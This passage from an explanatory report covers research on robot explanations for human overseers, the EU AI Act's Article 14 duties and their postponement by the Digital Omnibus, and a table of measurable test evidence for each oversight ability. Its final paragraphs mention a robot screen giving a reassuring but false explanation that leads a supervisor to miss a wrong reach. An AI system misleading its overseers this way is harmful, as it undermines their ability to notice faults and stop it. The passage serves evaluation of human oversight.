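The real robot followed a route from a conventional planner, so none of the experiments tested an explanation of a neural policy on a real robot. The two blind or visually impaired participants in that study were the only people in the eight studies who were clearly intended users. The manufacturing interviews suggest that results from students and online workers may not apply in factories, because operators, team leaders and process engineers wanted different kinds of explanation. Trained operators might also know from experience how the robot usually fails, so they might gain less from an explanation or find its mistakes more easily.

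### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

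These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

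For most industrial robots, the more important change is that the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, lists the articles that still apply to products in that part, and Article 14 isn't among them. Factory robot arms will instead come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission must add safety requirements for AI. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), these must reflect the AI Act's key duties for high-risk systems. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for such systems, so machinery law will probably include similar wording, but the exact requirements and dates depend on what the Commission adopts.

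Article 14 doesn't prescribe a user study or set a pass mark. The technical standards that companies could use to demonstrate compliance were also late, which was the main reason for postponing the rules on stand-alone systems. Still, each ability in the article corresponds to something that researchers can measure:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Share of planted faults found, and estimated compared with actual failure rates |
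| Interpret the output correctly | Predictions of which item the arm will reach, including after swapped requests |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Wrong reaches missed with a reassuring but false explanation, compared with no explanation |
| Disregard the output or not use the system | Choices between the robot and manual work, scored by their results |
| Intervene or stop the system | Time from the first wrong movement to the stop, with false alarms counted |

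Ratings of trust or satisfaction would not demonstrate any of these abilities, and very high trust in a robot that often fails would be concerning. The wording on automation bias is also weaker than the test in the table, because it requires only that people can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely. A supplier might meet that requirement with a training session and a quiz. But a supervisor can understand automation bias and still let the arm take the ketchup because the screen shows "reaching for the milk", so an approver has good reason to ask for data on missed reaches as well.
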